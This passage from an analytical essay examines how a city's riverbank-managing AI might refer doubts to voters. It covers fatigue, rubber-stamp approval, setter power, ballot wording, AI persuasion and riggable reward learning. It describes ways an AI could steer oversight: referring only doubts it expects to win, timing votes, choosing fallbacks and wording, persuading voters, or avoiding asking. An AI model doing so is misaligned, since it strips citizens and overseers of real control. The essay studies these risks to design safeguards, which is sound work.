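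### Which way fatigue would push a referral

A "no" vote on a California proposition usually leaves the law as it is, and a "no" vote on a referral would likewise leave the AI's fallback reading in place. Suppose the AI has provisionally allowed tickets and the ballot asks whether to require free entry instead. A tired resident who votes "no" out of habit is then supporting the AI's reading. This could happen more often as the AI adds questions to a ballot, and its reading would win some close votes because the added questions had tired the voters.

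This is an inference from Californian propositions, and no study has tested it on referrals from an AI. It also assumes that residents see the AI's reading as the status quo. People who have always walked along the river for free may see free entry as the status quo, even if the AI has been allowing tickets since May. If the ballot lists A and B side by side, neither answer is a "no". Tired voters might then favour whichever comes first, as they did with candidates in California, so the order and wording of the options would matter more than the fallback.

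If the inference is right, the city could easily overlook the effect. Suppose the AI gives reading A an 80% chance of being right and makes it the fallback. A well-rested public would choose the right reading 90% of the time, whichever it is. A tired public that leans towards the fallback might choose A 95% of the time when A is right, but choose B only 70% of the time when B is right. (A lean this strong would require very close votes or much longer ballots than the Swiss ones.)

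The tired public is still right 90% of the time overall, because

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.90.$$

The value of asking therefore looks the same as before. But when the AI has chosen the wrong reading, the chance that the vote won't correct it has risen from 10% to 30%. The city clerk's record of past votes would even make the AI look more reliable. A would win 74% of such referrals with a rested public, a little below the AI's stated confidence of 80%, but 82% with a tired one.

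Making B the fallback would lead tired voters to lean towards B instead. If they favoured B as strongly as they had favoured A, the public would choose the right reading only 75% of the time, because A is usually right. The city would catch more of the AI's mistakes but would also make more mistakes itself. It might accept that for decisions where it particularly distrusts the AI, such as those that benefit a company with business before the city.

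A permit that expires has a similar effect. If the night market closes in October unless voters renew it, a habitual "no" ends the market, and the AI's reading survives only if enough people vote to keep it. The traders could reasonably object that they lost their living because the ballot was long. Shortening the ballot, or putting the question near the top, would reduce the lean toward "no" whichever reading was the fallback.

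## When approval becomes a rubber stamp

Suppose the riverbank AI puts 40 proposals to the city over ten years and voters approve 39 of them. Residents may have studied those 39 and agreed with them, or they may have stopped reading the proposals years ago. The voting record looks the same either way, but a referral protects the city from the AI's mistakes only if some residents still read the proposals.

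### What would happen to a bad proposal

Rubber-stamping means approving a proposal without examining it, so that a bad one would have passed too. To detect it, the city has to compare how often voters approve good proposals with how often they approve bad ones. Suppose 80% of the AI's proposals are good. If voters approve 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, a proposal that passes has about a 97% chance of being good. If they approve 95% of both, the chance is still 80% after the vote, so the city has held a referral without learning anything about the proposal's quality.

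A high approval rate doesn't show whether voters are reviewing proposals carefully or approving them without reading. If 97 of every 100 proposals are good, perfectly careful voters will approve 97%, but so will voters who read nothing and reject three of every 100 at random.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the reviewers' earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in their first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habit best explains the pattern. But the agents received updates during those months, and the team had no direct measure of code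 quality, so reviewers may have approved more and commented less because the code was improving.

Past approvals are also weak evidence of what people want in future. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI agents, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. If the city has approved 20 ticketed events in a row, the AI shouldn't conclude that it can stop asking about tickets.

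Rubber-stamping can be worse than not asking. If the AI decides for itself and says so, residents at least know that they can object. After a vote on a proposal that nobody read, the AI's choice has the public's authority behind it, and anyone who objects will be told that the city has already decided.

### Formal and real authority

Voters who approve a proposal without reading it may be acting sensibly rather than out of fatigue or laziness. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why approval can be the sensible choice for someone who knows less than the proposer. They distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Shareholders formally control a company's board, for example, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever the divisions below them propose.

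In their model, a principal (here the city) and an agent (the AI) can choose among several projects that look alike until somebody studies them. The principal's best project is worth $B$ to her and doing nothing is worth zero. At least one project is so harmful that she would never pick blindly. The agent's favourite project is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests match. The agent finds out what the projects are worth with probability $e$. The principal finds out with probability $E$, at a cost $g(E)$ that rises more and more steeply. Her expected payoff is

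$$u = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E).$$

The first term covers the case in which she has studied the projects and picks her own favourite. In the second, only the agent has studied them, and she approves his proposal because $\alpha B$ is better than the zero she would get by refusing. The agent then has real authority, even though she could overrule him at any time.

She studies up to the point where a little more study would cost as much as it is worth, which is where

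$$(1-\alpha e)B = g'(E).$$

The left side shrinks as the agent becomes better informed or more trustworthy, so she studies less. Suppose, for example, that the AI's favourite project is also the city's best with probability $\alpha$ and is otherwise worth nothing to the city. Let $B = 100$, $e = 1$ and $g(E) = 50E^2$, which gives $E = 1 - \alpha$.

| Match of interests ($\alpha$) | Chance that the city studies the proposal | Chance that a bad proposal passes | Share of all decisions that are bad |
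|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 95% | about 5% |

As the AI becomes more trustworthy, the city checks less, and any given bad proposal is more likely to pass. The city still ends up with fewer bad decisions, because the AI makes fewer bad proposals. The voters in the last row are almost pure rubber-stampers by the test above, and they are right to be. But if they believe $\alpha$ is 0.95 when it is really 0.50, they will study 5% of the proposals and nearly half of all decisions will be bad.

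Overload moves control to the agent in the same way. Aghion and Tirole let one principal supervise several agents, with a burden that depends on the total amount she studies. In the example with $\alpha = 0.80$, a single proposal has a 20% chance of a proper check. If the AI makes four proposals at once, each has a 5% chance, because the total amount of study worth the city's doing hasn't changed. The city formally decides four questions instead of one, but it catches no more bad proposals.

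Aghion and Tirole see an advantage in overload, because an agent who expects to get his way works harder at finding good projects. In their model, some overload is always best for a firm. But their agents are people who care about perks and careers, and nobody has shown that an AI needs this kind of encouragement, so a city shouldn't count on the benefit.

Urgency also leads to approval. When delay is harmful, the principal makes only a cursory check, or none if she trusts the agent enough. If the AI asks residents about the night market in May and the traders need an answer by June, residents will probably approve a proposal they would have examined in February. An AI that chooses when to ask therefore has some control over how carefully residents examine its proposals.

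### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts in which the company's coding agent asks for permission to run a command. They reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so the 97% proves little. But Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

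The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start, in which case fatigue explains less of the drop than it seems to. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to promote an automated check that replaces most of the prompts. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

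Even fresh testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue within a session can account only for the later fall in the share caught, from 17% to 5%. Some of the initial failure may be due to the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they usually show a command and not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

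People do better when they can understand what they are approving. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked about 60% of those seven. That is far better than 13.6%, though they faced only 18 prompts, and a much larger share of those should have been refused.

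In another group, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant did ask, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. The groups aren't strictly comparable, because people saw only the prompts that their own rules produced. Still, wanting to be asked evidently didn't make them more likely to refuse. A city that writes "ask us first" into its mandate could behave the same way.

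### Whether a referral is more like a prompt or a plan

The gap between 3% of prompts and 39% of plans matters to a city because the AI can write a referral in either form. A ballot question such as "Approve permit 114 for a night market with paid entry?" resembles a permission prompt. It concerns a single action, and voters need background knowledge to see what depends on it. The AI could instead ask whether organisers of riverbank events may charge for entry over the next five years, and list the concerts, moorings and charity runs this would affect. This question is closer to a plan because it sets out an approach that residents can compare with what they want.

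Referrals also come much less often than prompts. Swiss voters decide about fifteen questions a year, whereas a programmer can answer 50 prompts in a session.

But the 39% doesn't measure how well people examine plans. Some of the rejections are probably requests for changes, which a ballot doesn't allow. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, in which case even a casual reader would reject more of them.

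People can accept plans uncritically too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ways to reduce this risk, in which 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. The best method was to make reviewers identify the plan's assumptions. This reduced overreliance (accepting the AI's work when it is wrong) more than asking what would happen if a step changed, and it didn't make the task feel harder. Asking both kinds of question was no improvement. A referral about tickets could likewise state what the AI is assuming, for instance that organisers will keep prices low and that the footpath will stay open during events.

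### Models in which each question tires the reviewer

Two papers from 2026 model a human reviewer who becomes less reliable with every question. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, present a system called FALCON, which decides whether an AI or a human expert should classify each item in a series. The expert's workload $\rho$ goes up by one whenever the system hands over an item and stays the same when the AI handles it. Accuracy first climbs during a short warm-up, then declines along an S-shaped curve:

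$$w(\rho) = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(\rho - \bar\rho L)}}.$$

Here $w_{\text{peak}}$ and $w_{\text{base}}$ are the expert's best and worst accuracy, $L$ is the length of the series, $\bar\rho$ sets the halfway point of the decline and $k$ its steepness. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and falls towards 50%. In a series of 100 items, the expert's accuracy is about 92% after 20 items, 73% after 50 and 53% after 80. FALCON learns to reserve the expert for hard items and to stop referring items when fatigue makes the expert less accurate than the AI. Zhang and colleagues assume that the expert recovers fully before the next series.

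Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simpler curve for a person who reviews the actions of a coding agent. After $\ell$ reviews, the person's reliability is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr).$$

The reviewer makes no mistakes for the first $C$ reviews. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points until it reaches a minimum of 20%. With $C = 25$, reliability is 80% after 35 reviews and reaches the minimum after 65.

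Turan applied this curve to 125 actions that an AI guard had scored for risk. The guard lets low-scoring actions through and escalates the others to the reviewer. A dangerous action can get through because the guard never escalated it or because a tired reviewer approved it. Escalating more actions reduces the first kind of failure and increases the second, so the best policy is somewhere between escalating nothing and escalating everything.

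| Reviews before fatigue sets in ($C$) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best policy escalates 64% of the 125 actions, which means 80 reviews, far beyond the reviewer's capacity of 25. This wears the reviewer out, but a tired reviewer who still stops one dangerous action in five is better than no reviewer. Escalating the last third of the actions does more harm than good because most are harmless, and reviewing them uses up attention that the dangerous ones need.

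Neither paper measures fatigue. Zhang and colleagues simulate their experts, and Turan says the result follows from the assumed curve. The 64% and 72% also depend on a set of actions that Turan chose for their difficulty, and two-thirds of those actions counted as dangerous. These figures therefore don't show how many of its doubts a city's AI should refer to the public.

### Measured fatigue

Real reviewers don't always follow such curves. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. These radiologists were raising more false alarms, which is the opposite of approving everything. The paper adds that performance can also recover, for instance after lunch.

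*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) separates two explanations that both models combine. The study analysed how 112 doctors and nurse practitioners responded to more than a million computer reminders about vaccines, tests and other care. With each additional reminder per patient visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But clinicians who saw more patients in a year were no less likely to accept reminders, and responses to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months.

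If voters resemble these clinicians, crowding and repetition would do more harm than the total number of questions. The city could then afford a fair number of referrals, provided that they didn't arrive together and the AI didn't keep raising the same doubt about tickets. (The clinicians' easy response, though, was to dismiss the reminder, not to approve it.)

### How many questions are worth asking

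Rubber-stamping lowers the value of asking, which earlier came to $L(r-p)$. Suppose that in a share $s$ of referrals the city's answer merely echoes the AI's recommendation. The AI then does what it would have done without asking, so the answer is worth nothing. The other answers are worth as much as before, and the average value of asking falls to

$$(1-s)\,L(r-p).$$

Let $L(r-p)$ be 10 and the cost of each question 2. Suppose also that the echoed share grows with the number of questions $N$ that the AI asks in a year, so that $s = N/100$. The net value for the year is

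$$N\left[10\left(1 - \frac{N}{100}\right) - 2\right] = 8N - \frac{N^2}{10}.$$

| Questions a year | Echoed answers | Average value of a question, before its cost | Net value for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 8 | 120 |
| 40 | 40% | 6 | 160 |
| 60 | 60% | 4 | 120 |
| 80 | 80% | 2 | 0 |

The best number is 40. The 41st question would add a net 3.9, but it would lower the value of each of the other 40 by 0.1, a total loss of 4. An AI that judges each question separately will miss this loss. It will find that each question is worth more than 2 and keep asking until it reaches 80, when the city gains nothing from the year's referrals.

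These numbers are invented, and the best $N$ depends heavily on them. If the echoed share grows twice as fast, the best $N$ falls to 20 and the net value to 80. If questions cost nothing, the AI should still stop at 50. If each costs 8, it should stop at 10, mainly because of the price. A referral to a whole city is closer to this last case, since adding even one question to a scheduled ballot is expensive. Fatigue matters most where asking is cheap, as it would be if residents could answer on their phones.

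Residents may also echo a high share of proposals from the first question. If that share were 83%, the proportion of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved early in their sessions, an answer would be worth 1.7 on average, too little to justify asking even one question. The city would have to make residents examine proposals more closely before deciding how many to send them.

### When the reviewer is an electorate

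An electorate has less reason to study a proposal than a single reviewer does. One resident's vote almost never decides the result, so each resident gains very little from reading the permit file. Aghion and Tirole find the same free-riding among co-owners of a firm. Each owner receives only a fraction of the benefit of studying a project, so each studies less, and under some assumptions about the effort required, the owners together know less than a single owner would.

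But the co-owners in the model need only one informed person, because they all want the same thing and can trust whoever has read the whole file. If each of 60,000 residents has a one-in-10,000 chance of reading it, the chance that at least one of them does is 99.8%. A resident who finds a flaw in the night market proposal, however, has to reach thousands of others and convince them that the objection isn't a private grudge.

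Parties, newspapers and organised opponents can study a proposal on everyone's behalf, and their reasons for doing so don't depend on casting the deciding vote. A party wants to win the next council election, a newspaper wants readers, and café owners stand to lose customers to the market. It also takes far less time for an expert to spend 40 hours on a proposal and publish a page about it than for 60,000 voters to spend ten minutes each, or 10,000 hours in total.

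The test for rubber-stamping has to apply to the electorate as a whole. Most voters may never read a proposal, but if a bad one would lose because the newspaper exposed it, the city isn't rubber-stamping. The Swiss evidence is mildly reassuring, since extra questions on a ballot didn't consistently make voters follow the government's advice more often.

Majority voting can hide rubber-stamping until it is widespread. Suppose the AI makes a bad proposal that 70% of attentive voters would reject, while every inattentive voter approves whatever the AI recommends. The proposal passes only if more than about 29% of voters are inattentive. A proposal that only 55% of attentive voters would reject passes once about 9% of all voters are inattentive.

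This changes how to calculate the best number of questions. Let $N/100$ now be the share of *voters* who echo the AI, and suppose that all its wrong proposals would lose by 70 to 30 among the rest. With up to 28 questions a year, the echo never changes a result, so each referral keeps its full net value of 8 and the total reaches 224. At 29 questions, the AI's proposals win every vote and the city loses 58. In reality some bad proposals would lose narrowly and others heavily, so the value would fall more gradually. But the city could still go from safe to unsafe without any warning in its earlier results.

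Expert scrutiny, like objections, may miss small losses spread over many walkers. It may also miss flaws in a proposal that every party supports. To catch these problems, the city could pay someone to publish the best case against each of the AI's proposals before the vote.

### Remedies

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), collects remedies for reflexive approval, including planted errors, breaks, rotating reviewers and reviewing related actions in one batch. It also warns of a feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. A city should therefore not let anyone reward its AI for winning votes.

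Planted errors are the most direct way to measure rubber-stamping, because the tester knows which proposals are bad. They may also keep reviewers alert. Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tell the screeners afterwards. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a laboratory version with 102 students, who searched for a T among many Ls. People tend to miss rare targets, and only one screen in ten contained a T. When the researchers added 50 screens that did contain a T, and showed the students where it was, the students found more of the Ts on the original screens.

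In a second experiment the students looked for both Ts and Os, and those who had mostly seen planted Ts improved mainly at finding Ts. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at shapes resembling the planted target but didn't search more thoroughly. Planted proposals to fell trees might therefore teach residents to notice tree-felling but not a bad lease. People can also learn to recognise the tests. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes interviews in which screeners said that some planted weapons were in places no terrorist would choose, because weapons there were too easy to find.

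People who notice an error don't always act on it either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct ratings, so they could partly tell the two apart, but they rarely revised their own ratings.

A city can't plant a fake proposal on a binding ballot. If it passed, officials would have to cancel the result, and residents would wonder which other questions were real. The city could instead run the test in an announced practice vote, or plant errors in proposals sent to the people who examine them for everyone else, such as council staff and the paid critic. Testing this small group would also give quicker results, because the city can test them many times a year, while an electorate gives one result per vote.

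**Asking people for their own view first** makes them commit to it before they see what the AI recommends. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that methods which force people to think reduced overreliance on an AI more than explanations of its advice did. People liked these methods less, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. In a related experiment in *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people judged products from customer reviews and an AI summary. The summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews than after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

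People can still be swayed by an AI after forming their own view. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates, then saw an AI's, and on average moved about halfway towards it. Moving halfway is reasonable if the AI is as accurate as the expert, but it also adds half of the AI's error to the final estimate. For a referral, the city could publish the two readings and the arguments from each side several weeks before it releases the AI's recommendation. By then, some residents would have made up their minds, and the parties and the newspaper would have had to take a position without knowing the AI's.

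The city shouldn't rely on residents' opinions of whether these remedies work. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study preferred the less effective of the two methods. In Yan's study, people in every group felt in control, including those who approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Participants in the product experiment often underestimated how much the AI summary had swayed them.

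Aghion and Tirole's model suggests another remedy, which needs no extra effort from most voters. An uninformed principal approves the agent's proposal because she expects it to be at least harmless. If some of the proposals he could make would hurt her, she does better to refuse until he gives her checkable evidence that this one won't. The city could likewise keep each of its AI's proposals off the ballot until the AI has published the facts behind it, such as the market's ticket prices and opening hours, and someone independent has confirmed them.

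## How the way of asking shapes the answer

Even when every fact in a proposal is correct, the AI can influence the vote through the way it asks. It can choose whether and when to ask, which options to offer, what happens if voters say no, how to word the question, and which arguments to give residents beforehand.

The AI's choice of which doubts to refer is easy to overlook because the ballot doesn't show the ones it left out. Suppose it meets 20 doubts about charging on the riverbank and expects voters to side with it on 12. If it refers only those 12 and silently decides the other eight, it gets its way on all 20 and wins every vote. The AI can also influence the result by choosing when to ask. A vote in August, after a popular concert, may go differently from one in February, after months of complaints about litter.

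The political theorist Robert Dahl argued that people must be able to decide which issues go on the agenda. Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, applies this to the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafted shared statements for groups discussing divisive issues. The researchers had a language model generate the questions and then vetted them, so the participants had no say in which conflicts they discussed. Wichers also objects that the designers made agreement the goal before anyone had spoken. A riverbank AI with the same goal might offer the city only one option, free entry except on Fridays, when visitors need tickets, because most people would accept it. Walkers who want free entry every day could then only vote no, because their preferred option wouldn't be on the ballot.

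### The power to make the only offer

In 1978, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model of a vote in which one body, the *setter*, makes the only proposal. Voters accept or reject it, and if they reject it, a known fallback applies. School budget votes are a typical case.

The question might be what share of the riverbank the city may rent to stalls that charge. Each resident has a favourite share and prefers outcomes closer to it. The median resident wants 50%, the fallback is 20%, and the AI wants 80%, perhaps because somebody told it to maximise rent. The fallback is 30 points from the median resident's favourite, so they will accept any share less than 30 points away. A proposal of 79% therefore passes in a yes-or-no vote, although a majority would have chosen 50% over 79% if the ballot had offered both.

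If the median resident wants $m$ and the fallback $f$ is lower, proposals pass up to a limit of

$$m + (m - f) = 2m - f.$$

| Fallback | Proposals that can pass | What an AI that wants 80% does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | above 0%, below 100% | proposes 80% | 80% |
| 20% | above 20%, below 80% | proposes 79% | 79% |
| 40% | above 40%, below 60% | proposes 59% | 59% |
| 50% | none | has nothing to gain by asking | 50% |
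| 60% | above 40%, below 60% | avoids asking | 60% |

The further the fallback is from what voters want, the more the setter can get. An AI that chooses both the fallback and the proposal could first read the mandate as banning all stalls that charge, then offer 80% as the alternative. An unpopular fallback meant to prompt correction carries the same risk if the AI also writes the correction. At a fallback of 60%, the AI does best to propose nothing, because any proposal that could pass would move the result away from what it wants.

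The setter's power depends on knowing what voters will accept. Suppose the AI's goal is 80%, and it thinks the median resident is equally likely to want 40% or 50%. The highest figure that resident would accept is then 60% or 80%. If the AI proposes 79%, it has an even chance of losing the vote and ending up with 20%, so on average the result is about 30 points from its goal. A proposal of 59% is sure to pass and leaves it only 21 points away, so it asks for less. Better forecasting removes this restraint. An AI that can predict the vote almost perfectly learns little from holding it, and can also push the result furthest from what voters want.

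The model allows only one proposal, but in practice voters may reject 79% in the hope of a better offer next year. And an AI with no preference about stalls has no reason to go as high as 79%. But the city can't easily tell whether its AI has a preference, and an AI that sincerely overrates the benefits of commerce would propose the same 79% without intending to manipulate.

### Wording

Small changes to a question's wording can decide a close vote. *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording* (Barber, Gordon, Hill and Price, 2017) reports a survey experiment in which wording that drew attention to the existing policy reduced support for changing it by 5 to 8 percentage points.

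The riverbank AI could ask, "May organisers of riverbank events charge for entry?" or "Should the city change its current rule of free entry so that organisers may charge?" Both questions are accurate if free entry is the current rule. With 60,000 voters, a wording effect of 5 points against tickets would move 3,000 votes, turning a 32,000 to 28,000 win for tickets into a 31,000 to 29,000 loss. Tired voters may also lean towards the status quo, but wording can affect voters who aren't tired.

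Wording that stresses the existing rule may not always favour it, so the city can't adjust the result on the assumption that it does. Robinson and Warshaw (2023), in *Ballot Measure Status Quo Bias Survey Experiments*, compared ordinary survey questions with versions that stressed the status quo and versions in ballot language. The questions covered Medicaid expansion, parental consent for abortion, background checks on guns, and marijuana reform. They concluded that status quo bias probably explains part of the gap between opinion polls and ballot results, but that the effect did not always go in the predicted direction.

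Testing the actual wording would be safer. The clerk could show one draft to a random half of 2,000 residents and a second draft to the other half. If support is near 50%, this test would detect an 8-point difference about 95% of the time, but a 5-point difference only about 60% of the time. It could rule out the worst drafts but couldn't show that a question is neutral.

Officials who write ballot questions can have a stake in the answer. Franklin & Marshall College Poll's *Ballot Initiatives* describes a dispute in Pennsylvania over limits on the governor's power to declare disaster emergencies. The Department of State, which is part of the governor's administration, wrote the text of two ballot questions, and Republican leaders called the wording biased. A riverbank AI that drafts a question about the limits of its discretion would have a similar stake.

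### What the AI tells voters

Residents who don't understand a ballot question may well ask the AI that manages the riverbank to explain it. In several large experiments, a conversation with an AI changed people's political views more than most campaign material does.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a candidate before national elections in the United States (more than 2,300 participants), Canada (1,530) and Poland (2,118). In the US experiment, a conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). This is more than the average political advertisement achieves, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

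The team also had chatbots talk to 501 people in Massachusetts, arguing for or against a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The effects reached double digits on the same scale. Among people sceptical of the measure, support rose by nearly 15 points after they talked to a chatbot that favoured it, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*. The sample was small (only 50 strong opponents talked to the chatbot that favoured legalisation), so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But a question about tickets resembles this ballot measure more than a presidential race, since few residents will have a party loyalty that settles it.

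In the US presidential experiment, Lin and colleagues told participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, although they had instructed it to support one candidate. Residents would probably assume that a city's own AI is neutral too.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK, using 707 political issues. Conversations with a model were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring arguments to the person added less than half a point. So an AI doesn't need residents' personal data or psychological tricks to steer them. Between 36 and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

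In the same study, 81% of the 466,769 fact-checked claims were rated accurate. The more persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the researchers told it to use information, and 78% were accurate under other instructions. Yet the false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion. When the researchers told another model to fabricate evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

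The follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Champion debaters who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. It still moved opinions by nearly 10 points.

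The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners felt the persuader had made things up. When the team contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on people's political behaviour as well as their attitudes. If 1,000 objections are enough to force a referendum on the AI's reading, the AI could talk people out of objecting.

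All of these chatbots had instructions to persuade. Nobody has measured the influence of a city AI that only answers questions, though it would probably be weaker. The participants had also signed up for a study. In the 2026 experiments on political attitudes, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, longer than most residents will spend discussing a ticket booth.

An AI may still lean towards one side without anyone telling it to. Wichers describes a working paper in which five leading chatbots kept recommending the Japanese Communist Party to simulated left-leaning voters, although more moderate parties held similar positions on the issues tested. The chatbots could read the party's website and newspaper, but most major Japanese news outlets had blocked them. If the traders on the riverbank have a detailed website and the walkers have none, an AI asked for "both sides" might give the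 traders' side at greater length.

Even a modest lean by the AI could decide a close referral. In Canada, the share of people who said they would vote for Mark Carney rose by 5 points after conversations with a chatbot that favoured him. If 12,000 of the city's 60,000 voters consult the AI and a net 5% of them switch from free entry to tickets, those 600 votes turn a 30,500 to 29,500 win for free entry into a 30,100 to 29,900 win for tickets.

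### An agent that can choose what it will learn

An AI might steer an answer because it benefits from getting a particular one. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their *reward function*, the rule that scores outcomes, while they are already acting. They learn it from what they observe, for instance by asking people.

In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor depending on which parent gives the advice. The child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. Success as a banker scores 10 and success as a doctor scores 1, because banking is the easier goal. A child who wants the highest score asks the mother, but learns nothing from her answer, because the choice of whom to ask had already determined it.

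Let $h$ be a complete history of what the agent does and observes, $\pi$ its policy for choosing actions, and $e(h)$ the average reward function it would hold after that history. The learning process is *unriggable* if

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,e(h)$$

is the same for every policy. It is *riggable* if the agent's own actions can change this expected result, and so shift what it expects to conclude about the values it serves.

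Referral becomes riggable if the AI scores itself by how well it carries out whichever reading the city chooses. Suppose it can score 10 under reading A (tickets allowed) and 1 under reading B (free entry). In a special election in June, mostly traders and their customers would vote, and A would win. On the November ballot, B would win. The AI would do best to ask in June, even if holding the special election lowered its score by 5 points, because 10 − 5 is still more than 1.

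The same incentive can stop the AI from asking. If both dates would produce B, asking leaves it with a score of at most 1. If it doesn't ask, it can keep treating A and B as equally likely, allow ticketed events, and give itself an expected score of 5. In a small simulation by Armstrong and colleagues, an agent that knew both parents would say "doctor" avoided them and went for the money. It scored 4.9 by its own estimate, but −0.1 by the reward function the parents would have given it.

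These simulated agents moved around a grid of twelve squares, and a language model managing a riverbank may not reason this way. But the city could create the incentive by accident, for example by rating its AI on how many events run smoothly under the current reading. Such a rating would look harmless because votes aren't among its criteria.

A stricter standard is that the process should be *uninfluenceable*, meaning the agent only discovers facts that its actions can't change. Suppose the AI thinks June and November voters are equally likely to choose A. Picking June doesn't change its forecast, so the process is unriggable. But if the two groups would disagree, the AI's choice of date still decides which reading wins.

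As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the agent to what would have happened under a fixed policy. An agent told to follow the instructions that somebody *would have* written without its involvement gains nothing by interfering with the writer. In the child's case, the parents could settle beforehand that only the mother's answer counts. A city could decide that only the November ballot, in the clerk's wording, can settle a doubt about the mandate. It would have to decide this in advance, because a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. But a city will also want to be able to correct its rules.

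Revel and Pénigaud argue that the way a decision is put to people shapes their preferences, and that no collective will exists independently of a procedure for expressing it. Polls and votes are reasonable but fallible representations of that will, and they respond to real changes in opinion. If this is right, asking the city in June and asking it in November could both be fair and still produce different answers.

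How much the way of asking matters depends on the kind of doubt. If most supporters of the mandate meant the same thing, a biased question can give a false picture of what they meant. On the delivery robots, residents will partly form their view while answering, so the city can't choose a procedure by checking which one finds the true answer. It has to choose one that people accept as fair before they know whom it will favour.

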